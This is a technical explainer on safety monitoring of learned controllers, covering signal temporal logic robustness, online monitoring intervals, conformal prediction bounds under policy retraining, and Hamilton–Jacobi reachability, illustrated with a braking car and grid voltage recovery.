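The computed number can understate how far a signal is from breaking a rule. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under a rule that it must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 before breaking the rule. The formula computes the distance for each range separately, which is 1 in both cases, and so gives 1. It gives 0 for the same signal under a rule that allows any value of at least 0 or any value of at most 0, even though no signal can break that rule.

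When a trajectory satisfies its rule, the computed number can understate the distance to breaking it because "or", "eventually" and "until" all take a maximum. The number is exact if the rule contains only predicates, "and" and "always". The car's rule meets this condition, so if the computed number is 5 m, the nearest trajectory that breaks the rule is exactly 5 m away. Fainekos and Pappas call the exact distance the robustness degree and the computed number the robustness estimate, but later researchers, including Yamaguchi and colleagues, usually call the computed number the robustness degree.

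The number is how far the trajectory can move with the rule still guaranteed to hold. To find how much the brakes or the road can change, an engineer also needs to know how far such a change can move the trajectory. If the car brakes at 3.7 m/s² instead of 4, its position differs from the original trajectory by at most 4.05 m. That is less than the 5 m margin, so the rule still holds. At 3.6 m/s² the difference reaches 5.6 m, so the guarantee no longer applies, and in this case the car does break the limit.

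Delays need a separate measure. In the voltage example, the trajectory has a margin of 0.02 in voltage but none in time, because the first reading above 0.95 comes exactly two seconds after the first reading below 0.90. If the voltage had still been 0.94 at that moment and reached 0.97 half a second later, the robustness degree would have been −0.01. *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) therefore defines measures of how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule in time as well as in space (the signal's value).

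A signal could also cross a limit between two samples. Fainekos and Pappas show that a verdict from samples holds for the continuous signal if the signal cannot move further between samples than the computed distance and the samples are dense enough for the rule's time windows. A car that travels at no more than 20 m/s and measures its gap ten times a second moves at most 2 m between samples, so a degree above 2 m in the samples proves that the gap never fell below 5 m in between.

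### Different units in one rule

"And" takes the smaller of two numbers even if they have different units. Suppose a rule requires a voltage to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit and the power on a line to stay below its rating. The voltage is 0.96, and the line carries 92% of its rating. The raw margins are 0.01 for the voltage and 0.08 for the line, so the robustness degree is 0.01 and the voltage counts as the critical limit. If the line's power is instead measured in megawatts, with a rating of 500 MW, its margin becomes 40 and the line will almost never determine the robustness degree.

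An engineer can divide each predicate's margin by the margin at the middle of its permitted range. The voltage band has a half-width of 0.05, so the scaled voltage margin is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The line's margin is still 0.08, so the line is now the critical limit.

Scaling by a positive number never changes the sign of the value, but it changes what the size guarantees. The raw value of 0.01 means that the rule survives any voltage change below 0.01 combined with any line change below 1% of rating. The scaled value of 0.08 allows the line to change by up to 8% of rating, but the voltage by only 0.004. Each guarantee covers only part of the remaining room.

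Other scales are possible, such as the change caused by a common disturbance. If a passing cloud typically moves the voltage by 0.005 and the line's loading by 2%, two such changes would bring the voltage to its limit and four would bring the line to its limit, which makes the voltage critical again. The choice of scale depends on what the operator expects to go wrong, and it has to stay fixed for values to be comparable over time.

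Mixed units can also hide the effect of retraining. Suppose the car's rule says that the gap must stay at least 5 m until the speed is 1 m/s or less, within six seconds. Speed cannot fall below zero, so the value of the speed predicate never exceeds 1, and neither does the robustness degree. Under the old policy, the car stops with 5 m more than the required gap, and the robustness degree is 1. Under the retrained policy, it stops with only 0.95 m more than the required gap, and the robustness degree is 0.95. The distance margin has shrunk by 81%, but the robustness degree has fallen by only 5%.

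### What the minimum hides

The degree for an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment of the trajectory. A car that comes within 1 m of its limit for an instant gets the same degree as one that stays there for an hour. After that, the degree for the whole trip can't rise above 1 m, so a second approach that stops at 2 m doesn't change it.

The "and" operator has the same effect across limits. Suppose a rule keeps the voltage of a 400 kV network between 380 and 435 kV. The degree is 18 kV at 398 kV, measured from the lower limit, and also 18 kV at 417 kV, measured from the upper limit. An operator who saw only the degree would see no change between the two voltages, although the nearer limit had changed. Displaying each predicate's value separately would show the change and add almost no computation, because the monitor has to compute all the values anyway.

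Averages take account of every moment but can hide a violation. A compromise is the smooth minimum,

$$\rho_k = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k\rho_i},$$

which gives the smallest values most of the weight. The table compares the three for a margin measured at five moments, with *k* = 2 per metre.

| Margins (m) | Minimum | Average | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
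| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, −1 | −1.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

The only trajectory that broke the limit has the best average. The smooth minimum distinguishes a brief approach from a long one, and since it never exceeds the true minimum, a positive value proves that the trajectory was safe. A negative value does not prove a violation, because the smooth minimum can be lower than the true minimum by as much as ln(*n*)/*k*, which is 0.8 m for five readings and 3.5 m for a thousand. A larger *k* reduces this error but also makes the result less sensitive to everything except the worst moment. The smooth maximum used for "eventually" overstates the true maximum, so a rule that contains both operators loses the one-sided guarantee.

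Smooth versions are popular mainly where a program has to improve a trajectory step by step, for example when robustness is the training reward, because the plain minimum gives the program information about only one moment at a time.

*Arithmetic-geometric mean* (AGM) robustness averages values in a way that preserves the sign, and *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) provides online monitors for both AGM and ordinary robustness. But a positive average is normally larger than the smallest value, so its size doesn't bound the disturbance the trajectory can absorb, which is a serious loss for monitoring. The plain minimum and maximum are still the most common choice in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

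STL can also express duration directly. The rule **G** **F**<sub>[0,1]</sub> (*d* ≥ 7) requires the gap to be at least 7 m at some point in every one-second period. An operator who monitors this rule alongside the 5 m limit can tell a brief approach from a long one, and the guarantees still hold for both numbers.

### Trajectories that have not finished

A rule about the next six seconds has no definite robustness degree after only two seconds. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) replace the single number with a robust satisfaction interval, which contains every value the robustness degree could still take. The monitor computes this interval by assigning each unseen reading the signal's full possible range, then applying the usual minima and maxima to both ends of the ranges.

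The car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². After 2 s the gap is 28 m. If we know only that the future gap cannot fall below zero, the lowest possible value is 0 − 5 = −5 m. The highest is 28 − 5 = 23 m, because the minimum gap over the whole trajectory can't exceed the smallest gap so far.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Interval for the robustness degree (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −5 to 55 |
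| 2 | 28 | −5 to 23 |
| 4 | 12 | −5 to 7 |
| 5 (standstill) | 10 | −5 to 5 |
| 6 (end of the rule) | 10 | 5 |

The interval always contains the final value, 5 m. But its lower end stays at −5 m until the rule expires, even after the car has stopped, because the monitor has no information that excludes a sudden jump forward.

If the upper end is negative, the rule is broken whatever happens next, and if the lower end is positive, the rule will hold. Otherwise, a yes-or-no monitor returns "unknown", as *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) explains. For an "always" rule like the car's, the monitor can confirm a violation early but can't confirm safety before the end. For an "eventually" rule, it can confirm success early, since one success is enough, but can't confirm a violation before the end.

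The recovery rule contains both temporal operators. Assume the voltage can never exceed 1.2. When it drops to 0.70, the interval for that moment runs from −0.20 to 0.25. As the voltage recovers over the next three readings, the lower end rises to −0.15, −0.07 and −0.01. At the two-second deadline, the interval closes to a single value, 0.02. The rising lower end gives a human operator some sense of progress.

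The width of the interval depends on the assumed range of each signal. Without bounds, the car's interval would extend to minus infinity. In *Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic* (2017), the journal version of the method, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues argue that bounds are reasonable because physical quantities and sensors both have limited ranges. The car's interval is still so wide because these bounds do not limit how quickly a signal can change.

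A model of the plant can narrow this range. After two seconds the car is moving at 12 m/s. If it can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 9 m to stop, so the upper end of the range falls from 23 m to 14 m. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to yes-or-no verdicts. Before operation, its method computes, for each time step, the set of states from which some sequence of commands could still satisfy the rest of the rule. During operation, the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the set for that time step.

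The faulty policy brakes at only 2 m/s². A monitor that uses only signals reports a violation after 3.3 s, when the gap falls below 5 m. A monitor that also uses the model reports it about a second earlier, when the gap falls below 20 m, because even full braking could no longer stop the car in time. By definition, no command can prevent the violation at that point, although Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra time allows corrective action. A backup could reduce the damage, but preventing it altogether would require an earlier alarm. Yu and colleagues' method also generally requires that the time windows of different operators in a rule not overlap.

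### Algorithm, memory and speed

A simple online monitor would recompute the whole interval at every new reading. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this by storing intermediate results:

1. The program turns the rule into a tree, with the predicates at the ends of the branches and the outermost operator at the root.
2. Each point in the tree keeps a queue of intervals, one for each moment that the operator above it needs.
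3. When a reading arrives, the program replaces the wide interval for that moment with the measured value.
4. It then updates the operators above, up to the root, wherever something below them has changed.

The step that takes the most computation is finding the largest or smallest value in a moving time window. To find the maximum, the program keeps a queue of readings. When a new reading arrives, the program discards every older one that is no larger, because the new reading will stay in the window longer and the older ones can't be the maximum again. The largest value is therefore always at the front of the queue. Each reading enters and leaves the queue at most once, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of readings. In the voltage recovery, each new reading is higher than the last, so the queue never holds more than one of them.

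Memory can stay small even for rules with no end time. For "the gap is always at least 5 m", the program has to store only the smallest value so far. For the recovery rule, it has to store one summary value and the readings from the last two seconds, which is about 100 readings at 50 a second. In a 2017 paper, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that bounded memory is always enough for rules with no end time if the minimum time between readings is known.

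The 2015 tests measured how monitoring affected simulation time. One used an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system, which runs about five times slower than real time. For one rule about overshoot, the monitor stopped 801 of 1,000 simulations early, which reduced the total time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. With settings that never allowed an early stop, monitoring added less than 0.2% to the total time.

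The second test checked students' robot controllers against nine rules. On eight of them, the algorithm ran about 45 to 84 times faster than full recomputation. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the overhead as below 1% of simulation time, but their figures for the ninth rule show about 1,500 seconds of monitoring for 253 minutes of simulation, or 10%. With roughly 1,000 readings per trajectory, monitoring took an average of about 1 millisecond per reading for the slowest rule and 4 microseconds for the fastest. The readings were 5 milliseconds apart, so on average even the slowest rule's update finished before the next reading. These averages don't show the longest single update, which determines whether a monitor can meet a hard deadline.

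### Monitoring tools and rules that nothing has tested

RTAMT, the software library that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, turns an STL rule into a monitor. It connects to the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software, and to Simulink, a simulation program. Engineers can use a Python version for quick trials or a C++ version for speed.

RTAMT can rewrite a rule about the future in terms of the past, then wait until all the necessary readings have arrived and give a single value. For example, "if the voltage is below 0.90, it reaches 0.95 within two seconds" becomes "if the voltage was below 0.90 two seconds ago, it has reached 0.95 since". The value is exact but describes the rule as of two seconds ago. If the rule also has to hold throughout the next ten seconds, the total delay is twelve seconds. An operator who needs a current figure can apply the rewritten rule to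 the past ten seconds instead.

A trajectory can also score well on a rule because it never triggers the rule. If the voltage stays at 0.98 for ten seconds, the trajectory's robustness degree for the recovery rule is 0.08, four times that of the trajectory that recovered from a dip. This score provides no evidence about how the controller would handle a fault.

RTAMT includes an extension that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that every request must receive a grant within five time units, where a signal of 3 or more counts as a request or a grant. In one trajectory, the request signal never reaches 3. Ordinary robustness is +1, but output robustness, which treats the inputs as fixed, is infinite, which shows that the rule was never tested. In another trajectory, a request receives no grant. Ordinary robustness is −1 because lowering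 the request signal by 1 would cancel the request. Output robustness is −2 because the grant signal fell short by 2. For voltage recovery, an engineer would need a separate input signal for the fault, since the rule above uses the same voltage as trigger and response.

### Monitoring a learned controller

Like the phasor-based grid indices, these calculations do not use the controller's weights. For the same STL rule and sampling rate, a monitor therefore needs the same amount of computation for a network with millions of weights as for a hand-written control rule. Its values can also be interpreted the same way after the network is retrained.

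But the monitor shows that a policy has become worse no sooner than the car's current distance does. Two seconds into the braking, the smallest margin so far is 23.0 m under the old policy and 22.4 m under the retrained one that brakes at 3.7 m/s². A good policy and a bad one can even have identical scores before anything has triggered a rule, as with a voltage-recovery rule before the first fault.

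An engineer can account for the car's future motion by including a prediction in the predicate. The rule *d* − *v*²/8 ≥ 5 subtracts the distance the car needs to stop at 4 m/s², and under the old policy it gives the correct margin of 5 m from the first reading. Under the retrained policy it also gives 5 m at first, and still gives 2.6 m after two seconds, when the true margin is 0.95 m, because the predicate relies on an assumption about how the controller brakes that is wrong after retraining.

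## Predicting the robustness degree before the trajectory ends

A monitor can learn from recorded runs how the system behaves under its controller, instead of relying on an engineer's assumption about braking. It then forecasts the robustness degree of the whole trajectory from the part seen so far. These forecasts are sometimes wrong, so an operator also needs a bound on their error. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to compute a bound that holds with a stated probability.

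### Forecasting the trajectory or the degree

One approach is to forecast the system's next states and compute the robustness degree from the forecast, as Lin and colleagues' cartpole monitor does. The same predictor works for any rule about those states, as long as it predicts far enough ahead.

Another approach trains a network to predict a range for the robustness degree directly from the current state. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* that this may be more accurate because the network specialises in one rule, but that each new rule needs a new network.

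### From past errors to a lower bound

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, forecast the trajectory. They assume a set of independent recorded runs that come from the same distribution as the run to be monitored, meaning that each kind of trajectory is as likely in the recordings as in operation. Their method has five steps:

1. An engineer splits the recorded runs into two groups and trains the predictor on one of them. The other group contains the calibration runs.
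2. For each calibration run, the predictor receives only the data up to a chosen time and forecasts the rest.
3. The computer subtracts the actual robustness degree from the forecast one. A positive error score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. It sorts the *k* scores and picks the one at position *p*, counting from the smallest, where δ is the failure rate the engineer will accept:

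$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil .$$

5. During operation, the monitor forecasts the robustness degree of the current run and subtracts the chosen score, *C*.

The result is a lower bound on the true robustness degree:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(x) \ge \rho(\hat x) - C\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where *x* is the actual trajectory and *x̂* combines the observed part with the forecast.

With 100 calibration runs and a 5% failure rate, (*k* + 1)(1 − δ) is 95.95, so the bound uses the 96th smallest error. If the forecast for the braking car is 5 m and that error is 3.2 m, the monitor reports a margin of 1.8 m.

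The proof depends only on how the errors rank. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the 100 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the first 96 is 96/101, or just over 95%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any predictor, although a poor predictor makes *C* larger and the reported margin less useful. At a 5% failure rate, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

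Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft with a conventional controller. The rule required the altitude to stay at or above 750 m for the next 200 time steps (two seconds). They trained a recurrent network, which is designed for sequences, on 1,520 runs and used another 5,680 for calibration. In 100 test runs, the true robustness degree was at or above the bound 96 times, close to the 95% target. No run with a positive reported margin broke the rule.

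### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over both new runs and possible sets of calibration runs. In practice an engineer calibrates once and keeps the result, so the actual coverage may be a little above or below 95%. With 100 calibration runs, the chosen *C* has a 44% chance of covering fewer than 95% of future runs and a 2% chance of covering fewer than 90%. This variation shrinks as the calibration set grows.

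The guarantee also doesn't apply to each state separately. Suppose 4 of the car's 100 calibration runs were on a wet road, where the forecast was 10 m too high. Those runs have the four largest errors, so the 96th smallest error comes from a dry road. The bound could then fail on every wet road and still hold in 95% of all runs.

The guarantee is that in at most 5% of all runs, the monitor reports a positive margin and the rule is then broken. A run with a positive reported margin can still be less than 95% likely to be safe. For example, if the monitor reports a positive margin in only half of the runs, up to 10% of those could still break the rule.

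*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recorded road traffic. Its monitor estimates robustness degrees from images and has a 90% guarantee. One safety rule held at 96% of the moments tested. The monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. But it also certified 32% of the moments when the rule was broken. It could do this and still meet its guarantee because violations were so rare.

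The F-16 guarantee applies to a forecast made at one chosen time, 2.3 seconds into the run. A monitor that updates its margin 100 times in a run could calibrate each update separately to a 5% error rate, but an average of five updates per run might then be wrong. All 100 updates might be wrong in one run out of twenty, or five might be wrong in every run.

A guarantee for every moment of a run requires a larger error allowance. Hoxha and colleagues score each calibration run by its largest error instead of its error at one random moment. On a simulated crossroad, this raised the allowance for a rule about the clearance ahead from 0.33 to 5.78, in the same units as the clearance. The rule was never broken in the test, but the share of moments that the monitor could certify as safe fell from 98.9% to 54.2%.

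### Bounding every future state

Because a single bound on the robustness degree does not show which part of a rule is at risk, Lindemann and colleagues also offer an "indirect" method, which calculates an error bound for the predicted state at each future time step. The monitor finds the worst value of each predicate within those bounds and combines the values with the usual minima and maxima. An operator can see, for example, that the voltage limit is at risk in about three seconds but the line limit is not.

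To make all the bounds hold at the same time, the method divides the allowed failure rate by the number of steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, 5% becomes 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the formula selects the largest error recorded at each step. The resulting margins were lower than those from a single bound on the robustness degree.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) divide the error at each step by the largest error seen at that step in separate data, then keep only the largest of these ratios from each calibration run. Each run then has one score that covers all its steps, so the failure rate doesn't have to be split among them, and 19 runs are again enough for a finite bound at 5%.

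### When several futures are possible

A car approaching a crossroad may turn left, turn right or go straight. If turning right breaks a rule and the other choices are safe, a single interval for the robustness degree must cover both outcomes, so it gives little information about either.

Cairoli and colleagues calculate a separate interval for each manoeuvre, or mode. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples, to generate many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts these by mode. For each mode, they take the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the robustness degree, then widen or narrow it based on the errors in calibration runs of that mode. They aim for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the true values fall inside the interval.

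In five simulated tests, they compared these intervals with a single interval for all modes. The table gives average widths in each rule's units.

| Test | Width of single interval | Total width of separate intervals | Coverage in each mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Crossroad, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
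| Crossroad, distance to another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Crossroad, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

Using a separate interval for each mode cut the width by about half where the modes led to clearly different robustness degrees, but increased it by 18% for the distance to the other car, where every mode was safe. In the room with obstacles, the system rarely took two of the four routes, which left too few examples and made some intervals infinite. Cairoli and colleagues report that every mode met the coverage target, but three of their coverage figures are between 86% and 88%.

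If a policy update makes the car turn right more often but doesn't change the runs within each mode, the separate intervals remain valid. A single interval could lose its coverage, because its average depends on how common each mode is.

### Camera images and changing rules

The methods so far assume that the monitor can measure the states its rules refer to. With a camera, it must estimate distances and speeds from images, which adds another source of error. Hoxha and colleagues address this problem for rules about the recent past, such as "the clearance ahead has stayed above its limit for the last 16 steps". Their monitor estimates the current robustness degree and does not forecast.

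It also lets operators change the rule without collecting new data. Hoxha and colleagues start from seven basic quantities and five time windows. Applying "always" or "eventually" to each combination gives 70 building blocks. A network estimates the robustness degree of every block, and one calibration provides lower bounds for all of them. The robustness degree of any rule that joins blocks with "and" or "or" is computed by taking minima and maxima of the blocks' values, so doing the same with their lower bounds gives a valid lower bound for the rule.

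Another version estimates only the seven current values and stores them over time. This is easier for the network, but the error allowance must cover the worst estimate in the whole window. Hoxha and colleagues compared both versions on a simulated crossroad, with 1,000 calibration runs, and on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded traffic, with 1,066. The table shows the allowances for the clearance ahead at a random moment, with a 90% guarantee and separate calibration for each rule.

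| Data and window | 70 building blocks | Seven current values |
|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, 1 step | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Crossroad, 16 steps | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 1.91 | 2.94 |

A single allowance for all the rules at once would be at least as large. The Waymo images were simple bird's-eye views drawn from the recorded positions of vehicles, so the test does not show how the monitor performs under glare or with a dirty lens.

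*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a monitor that compares images instead of physical quantities. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far these are from the numbers for a reference image, such as one of a robot at its goal. In a simulated navigation task, a conformal threshold raised the share of goal arrivals that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. The monitor can also compute a robustness degree, but in units of image similarity, which an operator cannot convert into metres or volts.

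### Why a new policy breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the current run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. That distribution depends on the plant, its surroundings and the policy, so retraining the policy can invalidate the bound even if nothing else changes.

When the retrained car policy brakes at 3.7 m/s², the true margin is 0.95 m, but at the start of braking the old predictor still forecasts 5 m. Its error is now 4.05 m, which exceeds the 3.2 m allowance. Subtracting that allowance from the forecast gives a reported margin of 1.8 m, almost twice the true one.

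If the retrained policy brakes harder than the old one, its margin would be larger than forecast, so the bound would probably still hold. But the old calibration runs cannot show whether retraining made the policy better or worse.

Lindemann and colleagues' tests on two neural network controllers show that the allowance depends on the policy. Both controllers steered a simulated car around the same long bend. One had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the other used a safety certificate learned from expert driving. For each controller, the researchers collected 1,000 runs, trained a predictor and calibrated it on 200 runs. The rule limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane. The bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller, but the certificate-based controller needed a smaller allowance, perhaps because it steered more consistently. Using the smaller allowance for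 the imitation-trained controller would probably have produced margins that were too high.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Zhao and colleagues keep the old calibration runs and assume a limit on how much the distribution has changed. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the distance is at most ε, their formula reduces to

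$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil .$$

The monitor therefore uses a larger error from the same list. The table shows the result for the braking car with 100 calibration runs and a 5% failure rate, assuming normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.9 m. The 96th smallest error is then about 3.2 m.

| Assumed limit on the shift, ε | Position of the error used | Typical allowance | Reported margin | Fewest runs needed |
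|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96th | 3.2 m | 1.8 m | 19 |
| 0.02 | 98th | 3.7 m | 1.3 m | 33 |
| 0.04 | 100th | 4.8 m | 0.2 m | 99 |
| 0.05 | none | infinite | none | impossible |

Once ε reaches the accepted failure rate, no amount of old data gives a finite bound. In this example, a limit of 0.04 covers a shift in the errors of only about 0.2 m, which corresponds to a change in braking from 4 to about 3.98 m/s². The change to 3.7 m/s² has a total variation distance of about 0.7. The method can therefore handle small differences but not a policy update that noticeably changes how the car drives.

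Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 altitudes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration runs and 3.5 feet to the test runs. They accepted a 20% failure rate and set ε to 0.142. With 2,000 calibration runs, the formula then selects the 1,885th smallest error instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, the adjusted bound on the robustness degree reached the 80% target, but the ordinary one did not. At a 5% failure rate, the same ε would have given no finite bound.

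An engineer also needs a basis for the assumed limit. In a second case study, a simulated robot arm picks up a box, and the starting area in the test was one centimetre further along both axes than in calibration. That change alone gives a total variation distance of about 0.10 between the distributions of starting positions. The distance between the distributions of error scores can be smaller, but Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under the new conditions. An engineer with that many new runs could use them to recalibrate instead.

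*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) derives the same kind of adjusted bound for rules about space as well as time.

### Recalibration after an update

An engineer recalibrates by running the new policy, calculating new error scores and replacing *C*. The predictor can stay the same, because the guarantee holds for any predictor. In the car example, the old predictor's errors are now about 4.05 m larger, so the 96th smallest is about 7.25 m. With a forecast of 5 m, the monitor reports −2.25 m. The engineer can no longer rule out a violation at the 95% level, although the negative value does not predict one.

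Retraining the predictor might not raise this figure, because calibration already cancels out a constant error in the forecast. The reported margin rises only if the new predictor's errors vary less. If the new predictor correctly forecasts 0.95 m but its errors vary as much as before, the allowance returns to 3.2 m and the reported margin is still −2.25 m.

Cairoli and colleagues also recalibrate their monitor when a new car or pedestrian appears. The monitor simulates the new road user's possible movements with another generative model and updates the calibration scores. Simulation is much faster than collecting real runs, but the guarantee applies to real traffic only if the simulated road users behave like real ones.

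Like STL monitors that do not forecast, these monitors do not need access to the policy's weights and take little computation to run. During operation, they only run the predictor, evaluate the rule and subtract a stored number. Generating many trajectories takes more computation, but Cairoli and colleagues describe the time as constant and generally very low, because a graphics processor can generate the trajectories in parallel.

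The main drawback is that every version of the policy needs fresh calibration runs. The simulator that Lindemann and colleagues used for the two driving controllers runs in real time, and they had too little calibration data to test the indirect method on those controllers. For a grid controller, the most important runs are those that follow a serious fault. Operators cannot cause such faults on purpose, so these runs have to come from a simulator, and any difference between the simulator and the real grid is another shift that the bound does not cover.

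## The margin left under the best available control

A margin calculated independently of the policy needs no recalibration when the policy changes. The braking car has 30 m of room under full braking, whichever network controls it. For systems with no simple stopping formula, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes this best-control margin by solving an equation backwards in time.

### The value function and its equation

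Let *x* be the state of the plant, *u* the control and *w* a disturbance such as wind or a slope. The function *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) gives the rate at which the state changes, and ℓ(*x*) is again the signed distance to the limit. The value function is

$$V(x,t) = \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\,\min_{\tau\in[t,T]} \ell\big(x(\tau)\big).$$

The value *V* is the closest the system comes to the limit between now and a horizon *T* when the control maximizes that distance and the disturbance minimizes it. If *V* is positive, some control keeps the system within its limits until *T* against every disturbance in the stated range. The states where *V* is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force the system to the limit or past it.

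*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game in which the disturbance can respond instantly to the control. Real wind does not do that, but the assumption ensures that no disturbance within the range can do more harm than the calculation allows for.

Nobody can try every possible control signal, so solvers use an equation that the value function must satisfy at each state and time:

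$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{w}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,w),\ \ \ell(x)-V\Big\}=0, \qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x).$$

- The gradient ∇*V* shows how much the margin changes with each state variable, so ∇*V*·*f* is the rate at which the margin changes as the system moves.
- The max and min select the best command and the worst disturbance at that instant. Engineers call the result the Hamiltonian.
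- The term ∂*V*/∂*t* accounts for the time left until the horizon.
- The difference ℓ − *V* cannot be negative, because the closest approach can't be further from the limit than the system is now.
- At the horizon no time is left, so the margin equals the present distance. Solvers start from this condition and work backwards.

The outer minimum means that at least one of the two expressions is zero and neither is negative. If the closest approach is still ahead, the margin stays constant under the best control and worst disturbance. Otherwise, the margin equals the current distance.

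The car has two state variables, the gap *d* and the speed *v*. The gap shrinks at rate *v*, and the speed falls at the braking rate *a*, which can be anything from 0 to 8 m/s². Full braking stops the car in *v*²/16, so for any horizon long enough to include the stop,

$$V = d - 5 - \frac{v^2}{16}.$$

At 60 m and 20 m/s this is 60 − 5 − 25 = 30 m. To check it against the equation, note that *V* rises by 1 for each metre of gap and falls by *v*/8 for each extra metre per second. Its rate of change is therefore

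$$\nabla V\cdot f = -v + \frac{va}{8} = -v\Big(1-\frac{a}{8}\Big),$$

which is largest at *a* = 8, where it is zero. The other expression, ℓ − *V*, equals *v*²/16, which is never negative, so the equation holds.

A shorter horizon gives a larger margin. The margin is 39 m with a one-second horizon and 31 m with a two-second horizon. It stays at 30 m from 2.5 seconds onward, since the car needs 2.5 seconds to stop. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses only this converged, time-independent value.

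Disturbances lower the margin. If a slope or tailwind can reduce the braking deceleration by up to 1 m/s², the divisor falls from 16 to 14 and the margin drops to 26.4 m.

### Cheap to read, expensive to compute

For most plants the equation has no closed-form solution, so a computer solves it on a grid of states and stores the values in a table. During operation, the monitor finds the grid points around the current state and interpolates between their values. This takes almost no time, but it requires an accurate measurement of the state. If the car's true speed is 21 m/s and the sensor shows 20 m/s, the monitor reports a margin of 30 m when the margin under the best control is 27.4 m.

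Building the table is much harder. With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two variables need 10⁴ values. Four dimensions need 10⁸ values, or 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and six need 10¹² values, or 4 terabytes. A power-grid model with an angle and a speed for each of three generators has six dimensions. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance* puts the typical limit for grid methods at fewer than six dimensions.

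Faster hardware helps in low dimensions. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 ms on a workstation graphics processor, with 31 points per dimension. With 51 points per dimension, the grid had 7 times as many points in total but took about 13 times as long to solve (0.22 s), because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. By the same scaling, 100 points per dimension would take roughly 6 s, and each further dimension would multiply that by at least 100.

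A solver this fast could update the margin when the road becomes slippery, whereas a table computed in advance would still be based on dry-road braking. Weekly and Bayen leave it to future work to test this benefit directly on a robot whose disturbances change during a mission.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a neural network to estimate *V* from a state and a time. Training does not require correct values of *V*. The program draws random states and times, substitutes the network's output and its gradients into the left side of the equation, and adjusts the weights to bring the result closer to zero.

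Suppose a network has learned *d* − 5 − *v*²/20 for the car, as if the brakes could deliver 10 m/s². Its output would be a margin of 35 m. At 20 m/s the left side of the equation would be −4 instead of 0, so further training would move the learned function towards the correct one.

The network must also meet the condition at the horizon. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives a form that does so exactly:

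$$V_\theta(x,t) = \ell(x) + (T-t)\,\Pi_\theta(x,t).$$

Here Π is the network and θ its weights. The second term is zero at *t* = *T* for any weights. Training begins near the horizon and gradually extends to earlier times.

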